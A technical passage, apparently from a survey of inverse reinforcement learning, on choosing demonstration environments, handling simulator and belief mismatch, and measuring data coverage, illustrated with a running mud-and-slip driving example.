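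Usually nobody gets to choose the tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues let the learner propose a policy for each new task, and the expert demonstrates only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that might be the true one and acts on the reward $c$ at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the expert's policy is better than the learner's under the true reward $\theta$, but not under $c$. Writing $x_E$ and $x$ for the occupancies of the two policies, we get

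$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x_E - x) > \epsilon.$$

This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. With $d$ unknown rewards, it makes at most $2d(d+1)\log(4\sqrt d/\epsilon)$ mistakes. For 15 unknown rewards and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2,400, so it would be best to make them in a simulator. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes, because each task in an unlucky sequence can test a single reward and leave the learner with an even chance of being wrong.

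The bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can keep repeating the first demonstration and learn nothing about the rest of the reward. When the expert gives single trajectories, Amin and colleagues also have the expert start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual start might never reach that state.

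### Drawing levels from a generator

Randomly generated levels cause a problem when a network learns a reward by distinguishing the expert's runs from the learner's. If the expert demonstrates on 40 levels and the learner practises on thousands of others, the network can tell their runs apart by memorising the 40 layouts instead of comparing behaviour.

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, avoid this by drawing a small set of levels, recording one demonstration on each, and keeping the learner on the same levels while the reward is being fitted. The layout then no longer gives away whose run it is. Afterwards, a new agent trains with the finished reward on the full range of levels. The underlying method is adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018. Its network scores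 a step from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$r(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where the learned potential $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving a reward $r$ that transfers between levels. Results were worse without $h$.

On MiniGrid, where the agent must navigate two or three connected rooms, 40 levels with one demonstration each were enough for near-expert performance on new levels. Ordinary AIRL failed with 100 demonstrations and needed about 1,000. With only 30 levels, the agent did well on those levels, but the learned reward didn't work on others. In DeepCrawl, a dungeon game, 20 demonstrations were enough for two tasks and 10 for another. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, which, unlike human experts, can play any number of levels.

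Sestini and colleagues choose the demonstration levels at random. This works for preferences that matter in most levels, but it can easily miss those that matter in only a few. If one level in a hundred forces a choice about mud, a random set of 40 will contain no such level about two times in three. The gap would barely affect the average score on new levels, because such levels are rare there too. Sestini and colleagues can't tell in advance how many levels are enough, and they leave open how to use the reward learned so far to choose more.

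### Where the current reward could do worst

One answer comes from Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner starts with a prior over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. For a policy $\pi$ in environment $T$, it computes the loss compared with the best policy for each plausible reward $R$, and averages these losses. It then asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment where even the best compromise loses the most:

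$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\big].$$

In the choice between bare ground and the risky path, suppose $m$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When $q$ is at most 0.5, the risky path is at least as good as bare ground under both rewards, so there is no loss and no need for a demonstration. The best compromise loses 2.25 on average at $q = 0.75$ and 4.5 at $q = 1$. The rule therefore selects $q = 1$, where the expert chooses between mud and bare ground, and an optimal expert's first choice reveals $m$.

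If the largest such loss across the available environments reaches zero, the average of the plausible rewards gives an optimal policy in every one of those environments. The learner can then stop, even if it hasn't identified the reward.

When the designer can alter each state's transitions separately (free design), a version of ordinary planning can search for the worst environment efficiently. If the designer instead has a list of simulators to choose from, the program has to train policies in each one. For large tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the prior with a set of AIRL rewards, each fitted to the demonstrations from one environment. They also fit a combined reward, with one $r$ for all environments and a separate $h$ for each. The expert next demonstrates in the environment where the policy for the combined reward does worst according to the separate rewards. This takes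 a lot of computation, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

The first test of the Bayesian version used a maze with three goals and patches of lava, where the learner could move the walls. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze was fixed, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. The learner also failed to find all the goals from demonstrations in three random mazes.

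The larger tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives scores in ten environments where the expert had never demonstrated, on a scale where the expert scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
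| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, behaviour cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Varying the environment helped all three robots. Choosing it carefully helped in the maze and probably for Swimmer, but for Hopper and HalfCheetah a random choice did at least as well, within the margin of error. For Swimmer, copying the expert beat every learned reward, so the changes to its body and gravity evidently didn't require different movements.

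Bajgar and colleagues define expected information gain broadly enough that it could also be used to choose between environments with altered dynamics, but their experiments varied only the starting state.

### What each environment can reveal

None of these selection rules had a proven bound on the number of demonstrations needed to find a reward that transfers. Villin and colleagues prove one for a finite list of environments, assuming a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature and a reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$.

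Let $V_P(\theta)$ be the optimal value in environment $P$, including the entropy bonus. The information that $P$ provides about the weights is the curvature of this value:

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P(\theta) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(\tau)A(\tau)^\top\big],$$

where $\eta$ is one divided by the temperature. To get $A(\tau)$, we take each action in the trajectory $\tau$, work out how much it raised or lowered the expected future features compared with the policy's average in that state, and add up the results.

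In the slip example, with only $m$ unknown, the risky path leads to $9q$ discounted steps in the mud on average. If the expert takes this path with probability $p$, then $A$ is $9q(1-p)$ when the expert takes it and $-9qp$ otherwise. At temperature 1, the curvature is $81q^2p(1-p)$. With $q$ and $p$ both 0.5, that is about 5 per demonstration, which is why 20 demonstrations were enough. Whether the agent slips doesn't affect $A$, because the expert didn't choose that.

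The directions of $\theta$ with non-zero curvature make up the environment's identifiable subspace, which excludes reward shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states. This subspace is the same for every $\theta$ because a soft-optimal expert tries every action in every reachable state, so a given change to the reward alters its behaviour either for all values of $\theta$ or for none.

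Before the expert demonstrates anything, a program can therefore run a random policy in a simulation of each environment to work out which parts of the reward an expert's demonstrations there could reveal. It can't yet tell how many demonstrations each part will take, because the amount of curvature depends on $\theta$.

### Rotation first, then information gain

Information from separate demonstrations adds up. If the expert has demonstrated in environments $P_1,\dots,P_k$, the total is $\mathcal{H}_k = \sum_i \mathcal{H}_{P_i}(\theta)$, and the uncertainty about $\theta$ forms an ellipsoid that is narrow in the directions with a lot of information. The information gain of an environment compares what it would add with what we already have, in the direction where the comparison is most favourable:

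$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P(\theta)\,v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\,v}.$$

The maximum covers every direction $v$ that at least one available environment can reveal. Suppose the demonstrations so far have given 100 units of information about gravel and 1 about mud. An environment that adds 5 units about gravel has a gain of 0.05, while one that adds half a unit about mud has a gain of 0.5. We should use the second, although it adds less information in total.

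Villin and colleagues prove that once the reward estimate is reliable, the loss from using it in environment $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The bound is therefore loosest in the environment with the largest $g_k(P)$, which is also where there is the most left to learn.

There is a circularity, because the curvature depends on the true $\theta$. The algorithm deals with this by starting with a warm-up:

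1. Explore each environment with a random policy and compute its identifiable subspace.
2. Collect demonstrations from the environments in rotation until there is enough information in every identifiable direction.
3. Fit $\theta$ to all the demonstrations, letting each environment's data affect only the directions that the environment can reveal.
4. Estimate every environment's information gain from the fitted $\theta$, collect demonstrations where it is largest, and refit.
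5. Repeat the last step until the budget runs out.

The restriction in the fitting step matters when outcomes are random. Without it, a lucky or unlucky run of slips could change parts of the estimated reward that the expert's choices provide no evidence about.

### The guarantee, and the part no environment reveals

Suppose the learner collects $m$ demonstrations in each of $n$ rounds, and the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in every environment on the list is then at most a constant times

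$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U \log(nm)\log(\eta\, d_\star nm/\delta)}{nm}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of demonstrations, not the reward for mud, and $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the whole list can reveal. The effective dimension $d_\star$ equals $d_U/\eta$ when the environment is deterministic and can be larger otherwise. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound.

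When the learner chooses environments by information gain, the number of environments affects only the warm-up. Adding 90 useless environments to a list of ten makes the guarantee for pure rotation ten times weaker, because the learner uses most of its demonstrations on the useless ones. A learner that follows the information gain rarely chooses them. The proof uses the fact that each informative demonstration shrinks the ellipsoid, so after a limited number of them no environment can add much information.

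However, the theorem's constants are enormous. Villin and colleagues' experiments used 100-step tasks with $\eta = 20$, and at those settings the condition for ending the warm-up would require more than ten million demonstrations, even with only one weight to learn. The theorem therefore can't explain good results after 100 demonstrations, although it does explain why the method should scale well.

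For an environment $P$ that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term of order $g_\perp(P)\,B^2$, where $B$ is the assumed limit on the length of $\theta$ and $g_\perp(P)$ is the curvature of $P$ in directions that no environment on the list reveals. For example, if nobody can reach the mud in any of the available environments, its reward could be anything up to that limit, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce the term. The only remedy is to add an environment where the expert can reach the mud. A designer who has a simulator of $P$ can check for this problem in advance, since the identifiable subspaces don't depend on the expert.

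### Ten environments and a hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had a list of ten deterministic environments and collected 100 demonstrations, one per round. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new stochastic environments. In the uniformly diverse lists, all pairs of environments were meant to differ about equally. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, some environments revealed similar information, while others were more distinct.

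| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With uniformly diverse lists of environments, nearly all the improvement came from using several of them, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. The choice mattered much more with arbitrarily diverse lists, where rotation barely beat copying the expert in a single environment, and choosing by information gain gave about a third less loss than rotation. The learner concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to many others and on the one least like the rest.

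Skipping the warm-up gave the best results, even though the guarantee requires it. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, spending a third of the budget on rotation raised the worst loss within the list by about 15%, and spending all of it on rotation roughly tripled that loss. Perhaps the learner already begins with environments that reveal something new, which would serve the same purpose as a warm-up. Still, a short warm-up uses little of the budget and seems a reasonable precaution when the first estimates might be poor.

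The other test used lists of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, 20 chosen demonstrations lowered the worst loss to the level rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The set-up favours choosing because each maze started from the walls of the one before, so many were similar. However, the method also did better than rotation with lists of five and 20 mazes.

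Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using the curvature at $\theta = 0$. This would be convenient if the expert were available for only one session. It worked quite well on the random problems but did worse than rotation in the mazes.

### Why impossible mazes were useful

In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off every goal, and the learner often chose these mazes. Many of them still had plenty of open space, so the expert's choices there could be informative. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that unsolvable mazes give no information at all, but that is true only when the walls leave the expert with nothing to choose between.

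In a solvable maze, the expert heads straight for a valuable goal, so we learn little about whether one ordinary square is slightly better than another. When the goals are out of reach, only these small differences affect the expert's decisions. At the temperature in these tests, an extra reward of 0.05 for an action makes it about 2.7 times as likely, other things being equal. An expert who wanders evenly over the open squares therefore gives good evidence that they are all worth the same. In the slip example, too, the demonstrations became informative once good ground was no longer guaranteed.

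People may not behave like this, though. A person in an impossible maze might search for a way out, or give up and stand still. If they stood still, a learner that assumes a soft-optimal expert would infer that they like that square.

### An expert who hasn't noticed the change

All of these methods assume that the expert adapts correctly to each new environment. Suppose we raise the slip probability from 0.2 to 0.5, but a driver with $m = -1$ still believes it is 0.2. The driver takes the risky path 99.5% of the time. The learner uses the true probability of 0.5, so it estimates that $m$ is 0.2, which would mean that the driver prefers mud to bare ground.

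Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who make some mistakes, such as one who is more careless than the learner assumes. The loss then grows by roughly the amount the expert loses through mistakes. But the extension requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The driver's apparent reward changes from −1 before the alteration to 0.2 after it, so the extension doesn't apply.

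It would be sensible to let the driver practise in each altered simulator and to start recording only when the driving has settled down. Switching environments would then take longer, so the designer would want several demonstrations from each one. The rate in the guarantee still holds for batches of up to $\eta\,d_\star H^2$ demonstrations, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. For a 100-step task, this limit is at least 10,000.

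Problem size is a more serious limit. The largest problem Villin and colleagues tested had 49 states and five actions, so the method had at most 245 weights to learn, and the features were known. The method also needs an optimal policy for every environment on the list each time it updates the reward. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but they haven't tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues' approach already works with simulated robots, but it has no comparable guarantee, and its advantage over picking environments at random was much less consistent in those tests.

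## When the simulator's dynamics are wrong

Choosing environments carefully doesn't help if the simulator mispredicts what happens in them. A model that overstates a car's speed on the verge leads the algorithm to infer wrongly that the expert dislikes the verge. Similarly, if the simulator leaves out a danger, the algorithm can mistake the expert's avoidance of it for a liking for whatever the expert chose instead.

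A driver with $m = -1$ chooses between the short path, which slips into the mud one time in five, and the detour. The short path is worth 5.4 and the detour 8.1, so a soft-optimal driver takes the detour 94% of the time. If the simulator treats the short path as perfectly safe, that path is worth 9 in the simulator, and no value of $m$ can explain the driver's choices. If we also let the reward on the detour vary, the best fit is 4 for a step on the detour, compared with 1 for good ground. The fitted reward therefore represents the driver's caution about mud as a preference for the detour. A robot with this reward that could stop on the detour would stay there and never reach the good ground.

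Smaller errors are harder to notice. If the path slips with probability $q$, the detour is better by $9q(1-m) - 0.9$, so the driver's choices reveal only the product $q(1-m)$, which is 0.4 here. A simulator with the wrong $q$ gives the wrong $m$:

| Slip probability in the simulator | Fitted $m$ | Highest slip probability at which a robot would take a short path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 (correct) | −1 | 5% |
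| 0.1 | −3 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | −7 | 1.25% |

Every row predicts the driver's 94% exactly, so more demonstrations of this choice can't reveal the error. Planning for the same road in the same simulator can't reveal it either, because the errors in the reward and the dynamics cancel out. The robot makes mistakes when it uses this reward with different dynamics.

An accurate simulator also gives the wrong reward if the expert's beliefs are wrong, as with the driver who hadn't noticed that the path had become more slippery. If this driver expects to slip on the path only 5% of the time, they take each path half the time, and a learner that uses the true rate of 20% infers that $m = 0.5$ instead of −1.

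We therefore need to compare the simulator with three things:

- the expert's world, which determines what happened in the recordings;
- the expert's beliefs about that world, which determine the choices;
- the place of deployment, where even a correct reward leads to bad plans if the simulator is wrong.

### The expert's world

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, although its own environment has different dynamics. In one of its examples, the expert always aims for a good state but slips into a bad one with some probability, say 0.2. Slips never happen in the learner's environment, so the learner can match the expert's visits to the bad state only by going there deliberately one time in five.

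In the mud example, the learner behaves as a soft-optimal learner would if $m$ were 0.85, so it values mud almost as much as good ground. If the true $m$ is −1, its deliberate trips earn 3.6 less reward than always going left. The same omission that made a learner fitted to choices overvalue the detour makes this one overvalue the mud, because it is fitted to visits.

Viano and colleagues bound the loss from such a mismatch by

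$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_L(s' \mid s,a) - P_E(s' \mid s,a)\big|,$$

where $P_L$ and $P_E$ are the learner's and the expert's dynamics and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound in the example is 36, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. To guarantee a loss below 1, we would need the slip probability to within about half a percentage point. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how quickly the required accuracy grows with the length of the task.

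Sometimes no policy can match the expert's visits, for example if the expert never slips and the learner does. Viano and colleagues propose a test for this that compares the ranks of two matrices. But the test doesn't require probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, so in this example it would accept a policy that goes left with probability 1.25 and right with probability −0.25. The test can therefore rule out a match but can't prove that one exists.

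Their remedy adds an opponent during training. The learner's action takes effect with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the opponent picks the worst action available. The program adjusts the reward until the learner and opponent together visit states as often as the expert did, then keeps only the learner's policy. With $\alpha = 0.8$ in the example, the opponent causes all the visits to the mud, so the learner can always go left and the loss disappears.

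In grid worlds where moves sometimes sent the agent to a random cell, this method did better than ordinary IRL when the expert's world was much noisier than the learner's, but sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. The designer also needs a rough estimate of the mismatch to choose $\alpha$, and underestimating it brings back much of the original problem. The opponent is limited to the simulator's actions, so it can't reproduce the slip if no simulated action leads from the short path into the mud.

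Imitation methods can also tolerate some mismatch without estimating it. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to imitate an expert with a torso half as long, and its method did better than several baselines. Tolerating the mismatch is useful for control, but it doesn't identify the expert's reward function.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

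The recordings themselves contain evidence about the dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use it by choosing the reward and the transition probabilities that together make the recordings most likely. For each trajectory, their method (SERD) adds up

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

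The first term measures how well the model explains the expert's choices, which depend on the reward and on the dynamics the expert believes in. The second measures how well it explains the observed transitions. If the expert's beliefs are correct, both terms provide evidence about the same transition probabilities. For example, if a driver avoids a path, that is some evidence that the path is slippery, even if nobody recorded a slip there.

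In the mud example, the choices determine $q(1-m)$ and the recorded slips determine $q$. The driver takes the short path on only about 63 of 1,000 trips, which gives a standard error of 0.05 for $q$. An estimate of $q$ one standard error too high would put $m$ at −0.6, and one standard error too low would put it at −1.7. Anyone, not only the expert, could improve the estimate of $q$ by driving the real path more often.

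Herman and colleagues tested SERD on grids made from satellite images. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest, so the expert had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. SERD estimated the dynamics and the expert's policy more accurately than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. It also did better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to another image.

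The test suited the method because there were only two reward weights and all forest cells shared the same dynamics. If every cell could have its own reward and slip probability, several combinations of rewards and slip probabilities would often fit the recordings. The method also requires a lot of computation. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, each sweep could take about four billion operations per parameter, unless the program takes advantage of each cell leading to only a few others.

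Herman and colleagues' formulation lets the expert's beliefs differ from the real dynamics, but their experiments assumed that the two were the same.

### The expert's beliefs

We can infer what an expert believes by watching the expert perform tasks whose rewards we already know. If we know that $m = -1$ and the driver takes each path half the time, the driver must believe that the short path slips 5% of the time. We can then use that probability to interpret the driver's choices in tasks whose rewards we don't know.

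Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this into a general method. They assume that a person is soft-optimal under a believed dynamics model $T$, which is the same in every task. For each practice task $i$ with known reward $R_i$, the action values must satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The program looks for the $T$ that makes the person's recorded actions most likely, with a penalty for violating this equation. It doesn't fit $T$ to the recorded next states, because those show what happened rather than what the person expected.

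With only one practice task, the assumption that the person believes every action leads straight to the goal can fit their behavior perfectly, but it is useless as an explanation. Practice tasks with different goals rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the believed outcomes of each action to outcomes that some real action could produce. This restriction suits a person who has confused the controls, but not one who expects an outcome that no action could produce.

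In tests on simulated users who had mixed up the controls in a seven-by-seven grid, the inferred beliefs about the controls became more accurate with more practice tasks. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the users' rewards, while IRL with the inferred beliefs learned them accurately. A version of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. This makes sense, because practice tasks with known rewards provide evidence that the unknown task lacks.

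Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. They crashed often, and their play fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. The program used the slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the controls that would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often.

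This is good evidence that the inferred model is useful for helping people, but slow reactions could produce similar play even if the players understood the physics. The study also didn't infer the players' rewards. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so a driver who is still learning about an altered simulator would be a poor subject.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2023) estimates the reward and the expert's beliefs together, with a prior on how accurate the beliefs are. In the mud example, this prior would largely determine how we divide $q(1-m)$ between the believed danger and the dislike of mud.

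Mistaken beliefs cause more trouble than ordinary carelessness. Villin and colleagues note that an expert who is more random than the learner assumes looks just like one with a scaled-down version of the same reward. Scaling the reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but moving $m$ from −1 to 0.5 can reverse the ranking.

### The place of deployment

A simulator may match the expert's environment, but the robot may have to work somewhere with more friction or softer ground. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) addresses this problem for behaviour foundation models with forward-backward representations. Its method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and chooses the policy vector $z$ more cautiously. It needs exploration data and demonstrations only from the original environment.

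The ordinary approach picks the $z$ whose policy best copies the expert's actions on average. Agrawal and colleagues instead imagine an adversary who changes the dynamics, and so how often the expert would visit each state, to make the average copying error as large as possible. If each transition distribution shifts by at most $\varepsilon'$ in total variation (the share of probability that moves to other outcomes), the expert's distribution over states shifts by at most $\gamma\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$.

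Their faster variant, RBFM-Light, therefore lets the adversary move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability directly between recorded states. With $\ell_z(s)$ for the copying error in state $s$ and $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, it solves

$$\min_{z,\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\ell_z(s)-\lambda)_+\big] + \varepsilon\big(\max_s \ell_z(s)-\lambda\big)_+ + \lambda.$$

For example, suppose one policy copies the expert perfectly in 90% of states but has an error of 1 in the rest, while another has an error of 0.2 everywhere. The first has the lower average error, 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, however, its worst-case error is 0.9, while the second's is still 0.2, so RBFM-Light selects the second.

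RBFM-Light's adversary can choose combinations of visits that no environment could produce. RBFM-Heavy adds a constraint that the expert's visits to each state be consistent with the transitions leading there. It is less pessimistic, but it has to train a small additional network for each task.

Agrawal and colleagues used exploration datasets from ExORL, a benchmark built on simulated robots. They pretrained each model on a million transitions, then gave it four demonstrations per task. After choosing $z$, they changed the physics:

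| Robot | Largest changes |
|---|---|
| Walker | 35% more gravity; double the body mass; 30 Nm of friction in each joint |
| Quadruped | Gravity tilted by 37°; much softer ground; control signals limited to 30% of normal |
| Cheetah | 30% weaker motors; 25 Nm of friction in each joint; 60% of the normal joint range |

Both variants generally kept higher returns than ordinary copying as the changes grew, and RBFM-Heavy usually did best. On the cheetah, moderate joint friction reduced ordinary copying's return to nearly zero, while RBFM-Heavy still moved well. When the limit on the quadruped's control signals became too severe, all the methods failed.

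After about 14 hours of pretraining, choosing $z$ took one minute with the ordinary method, five with RBFM-Light and ten with RBFM-Heavy. Two earlier robust methods that train a separate policy for each task took more than five hours per task and did worse in the walker tests with added body mass. But the experts in these tests were policies from a behaviour foundation model, which probably made them easier for such models to copy.

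The amount of pretraining data mattered a lot. In the walker's flipping task with added friction, 100,000 transitions gave erratic results with no clear winner. The expected ranking began to appear at 500,000 and was consistent at a million. A cautious choice of $z$ can't make up for a model that never learned good policies in the original environment. The source of the data mattered less, at least for the walker, where the ranking was the same with data from RND and from two other exploration methods, APS and PROTO.

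The theory doesn't explain these results well. With the pretraining discount factor of 0.98, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ covers shifts of at most about 1.6% in each transition. In a deterministic simulator, even a slight change in gravity replaces one certain outcome with another, which is a shift of 100%. A more likely explanation is that the robust methods copy the expert more evenly across the recorded states, which leaves fewer weak points when the physics changes.

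The robust objective also assumes that the expert's original actions remain the right ones. A driver with $m = -1$ would take a short path with a 1% chance of slipping, but not one with a 40% chance. If the slip rate rises to 40%, copying the driver more reliably would still send the robot down the short path, while a correct estimate of $m$ and an updated simulator would send it round the detour.

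### Pretraining on varied dynamics

A model can also learn to adapt if the exploration data come from many versions of the environment, but simply pooling the data doesn't work. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary forward-backward model averages the futures in its training data. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, the model's policy may suit neither.

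Belief-FB adds a network that takes a short exploratory run without rewards and summarises the current dynamics in a vector, which helps predict where each policy leads. An extension, Rotation-FB, also trains different sets of policies for different dynamics. In four-room grids with unfamiliar layouts, Rotation-FB scored 0.61 and the ordinary model 0.15. With a simulated ant in winds from new directions, Rotation-FB scored 640 and the ordinary model 250. A model given only a label for each training environment transferred poorly, scoring 780 in familiar winds but 50 in new ones.

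Belief-FB improved rapidly up to about 25 training layouts, after which more layouts added less than 3%. It also needed an exploratory run about as long as a full episode, which is convenient in simulation but may be unsafe for a robot on a real road. These tests specified each task by its reward, so they don't show how well the method would infer a reward from demonstrations.

### Signs of a mismatch, and the price of fixing it

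The most direct check is to replay the expert's recorded actions in the simulator and compare the outcomes. This is difficult when an action is rare. In 100 trips, the driver takes the short path about six times and slips about once, which wouldn't be surprising even if the simulator's 5% slip probability were correct. In 1,000 trips, the driver slips about 13 times, compared with the three slips expected at 5%.

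Another sign that the dynamics are wrong is a recorded transition that no simulated action can produce. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that uses a learned model to find such transitions and discard the demonstrations that contain them. The model can be hard to learn accurately. Discarding these demonstrations makes sense when the goal is to copy behavior, but in IRL they may show where the simulator needs correcting.

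We can also refit the reward with several plausible simulator settings. If $m$ changes from 0 to −7 when we lower the slip probability from 0.4 to 0.05, we shouldn't trust $m$ until we know that probability more precisely. To learn what the driver believes, we can ask them before each trip to predict what will happen. If the driver's choices change with practice while the road stays the same, the earlier choices probably reflected mistaken beliefs.

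| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an opponent (Viano and colleagues) | A rough size for the mismatch | Sometimes slightly worse results when the expert's world has little noise |
| Joint estimation (Herman and colleagues) | Recorded outcomes of the uncertain actions | Heavy computation; possible confusion of danger with dislike |
| Inferring beliefs (Reddy and colleagues) | Practice tasks with known rewards | More of the expert's time |
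| Robust choice of $z$ (Agrawal and colleagues) | Plenty of exploration data from one environment | Modestly lower returns if nothing changes |
| Varied pretraining (Bobrin and colleagues) | Many versions of the environment | An exploratory run at deployment |

The robust choice of $z$ also requires a value for $\varepsilon$. Agrawal and colleagues compared returns on changed ground and found that 0.8 worked best. A designer can make that comparison only with a simulator of the changed ground and a known reward.

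When the expert has mistaken beliefs, the designer may need two simulators. The program should infer the reward using one that reproduces what the expert expected. The robot should plan using another that models the place of deployment as accurately as possible.

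## Measuring coverage and testing the reward where the expert did not go

Even if every simulator is accurate, the learned reward may be wrong in the places where the robot will spend its time. The risk depends on how often the robot visits places that are rare in the data. Coverage coefficients measure this by dividing one occupancy by another. Scale a policy's occupancy $d_\pi$ so that it adds up to 1, and write $\rho(s,a)$ for the share of the dataset at each state-action pair. The worst-case coefficient is

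$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)},$$

leaving out pairs that neither the policy nor the dataset visits. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, $C$ is infinite.

Suppose a robot always takes the short path, where it slips into the mud one time in five. With a discount factor of 0.9, it spends 10% of its discounted time at the start, 72% on good ground and 18% in the mud. The table compares these percentages with those in two datasets, counting only states.

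| Dataset | Start | Good ground | Mud | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who always goes left | 10% | 90% | 0% | Infinite |
| Simulated runs, half of which go right | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.72 / 0.45 = 1.6 |

If the learned reward is wrong by an average of 0.05 per step across the simulated runs, its average error for the robot is at most 1.6 times as large. That is 0.08 per step, or 0.8 over the whole discounted task. But the simulated runs contain no expert choices, so they can't make the error in the mud's reward small. We need one coefficient for the transitions and another for the expert's choices, and here the second is infinite.

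*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys these coefficients for ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data. If a coefficient is infinite, we cannot reliably improve a policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and holding off if it is poor. In IRL, a designer who applied this check only to the transitions would approve the second dataset.

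Zhao and colleagues use an average instead of a maximum, so a few thinly covered pairs matter less. With $H$ time steps, $S$ states and data from a policy $b$, their coefficient is

$$C^\star = \frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}.$$

They prove that, in the worst case, the number of episodes any algorithm needs grows in proportion to $C^\star$. $C^\star$ is still infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data.

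### Which policy the data must cover

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the learned reward. Write $\pi^\star$ for the best policy in the target environment and $\hat\pi$ for the policy we get by planning there with the learned reward. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

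The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the learner's policy. The data should cover both policies. The expert's policy doesn't appear in this bound unless the target is the same as the source and the expert is optimal.

When the data come from the expert and we evaluate only the expert's policy, we can take $C^\star = 1$. This gives a good guarantee, but only for the policy we have already observed.

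The learner's policy is harder to cover because we don't know it until we have fitted the reward, and planning steers it toward places where the reward is too high. Conservative penalties can help, since a reward that is never too high can't make any policy look better than it is. With such penalties, Zhao and colleagues need coverage only of a near-optimal policy. Their penalties guard against errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy, but they don't determine which of the feasible rewards is the expert's.

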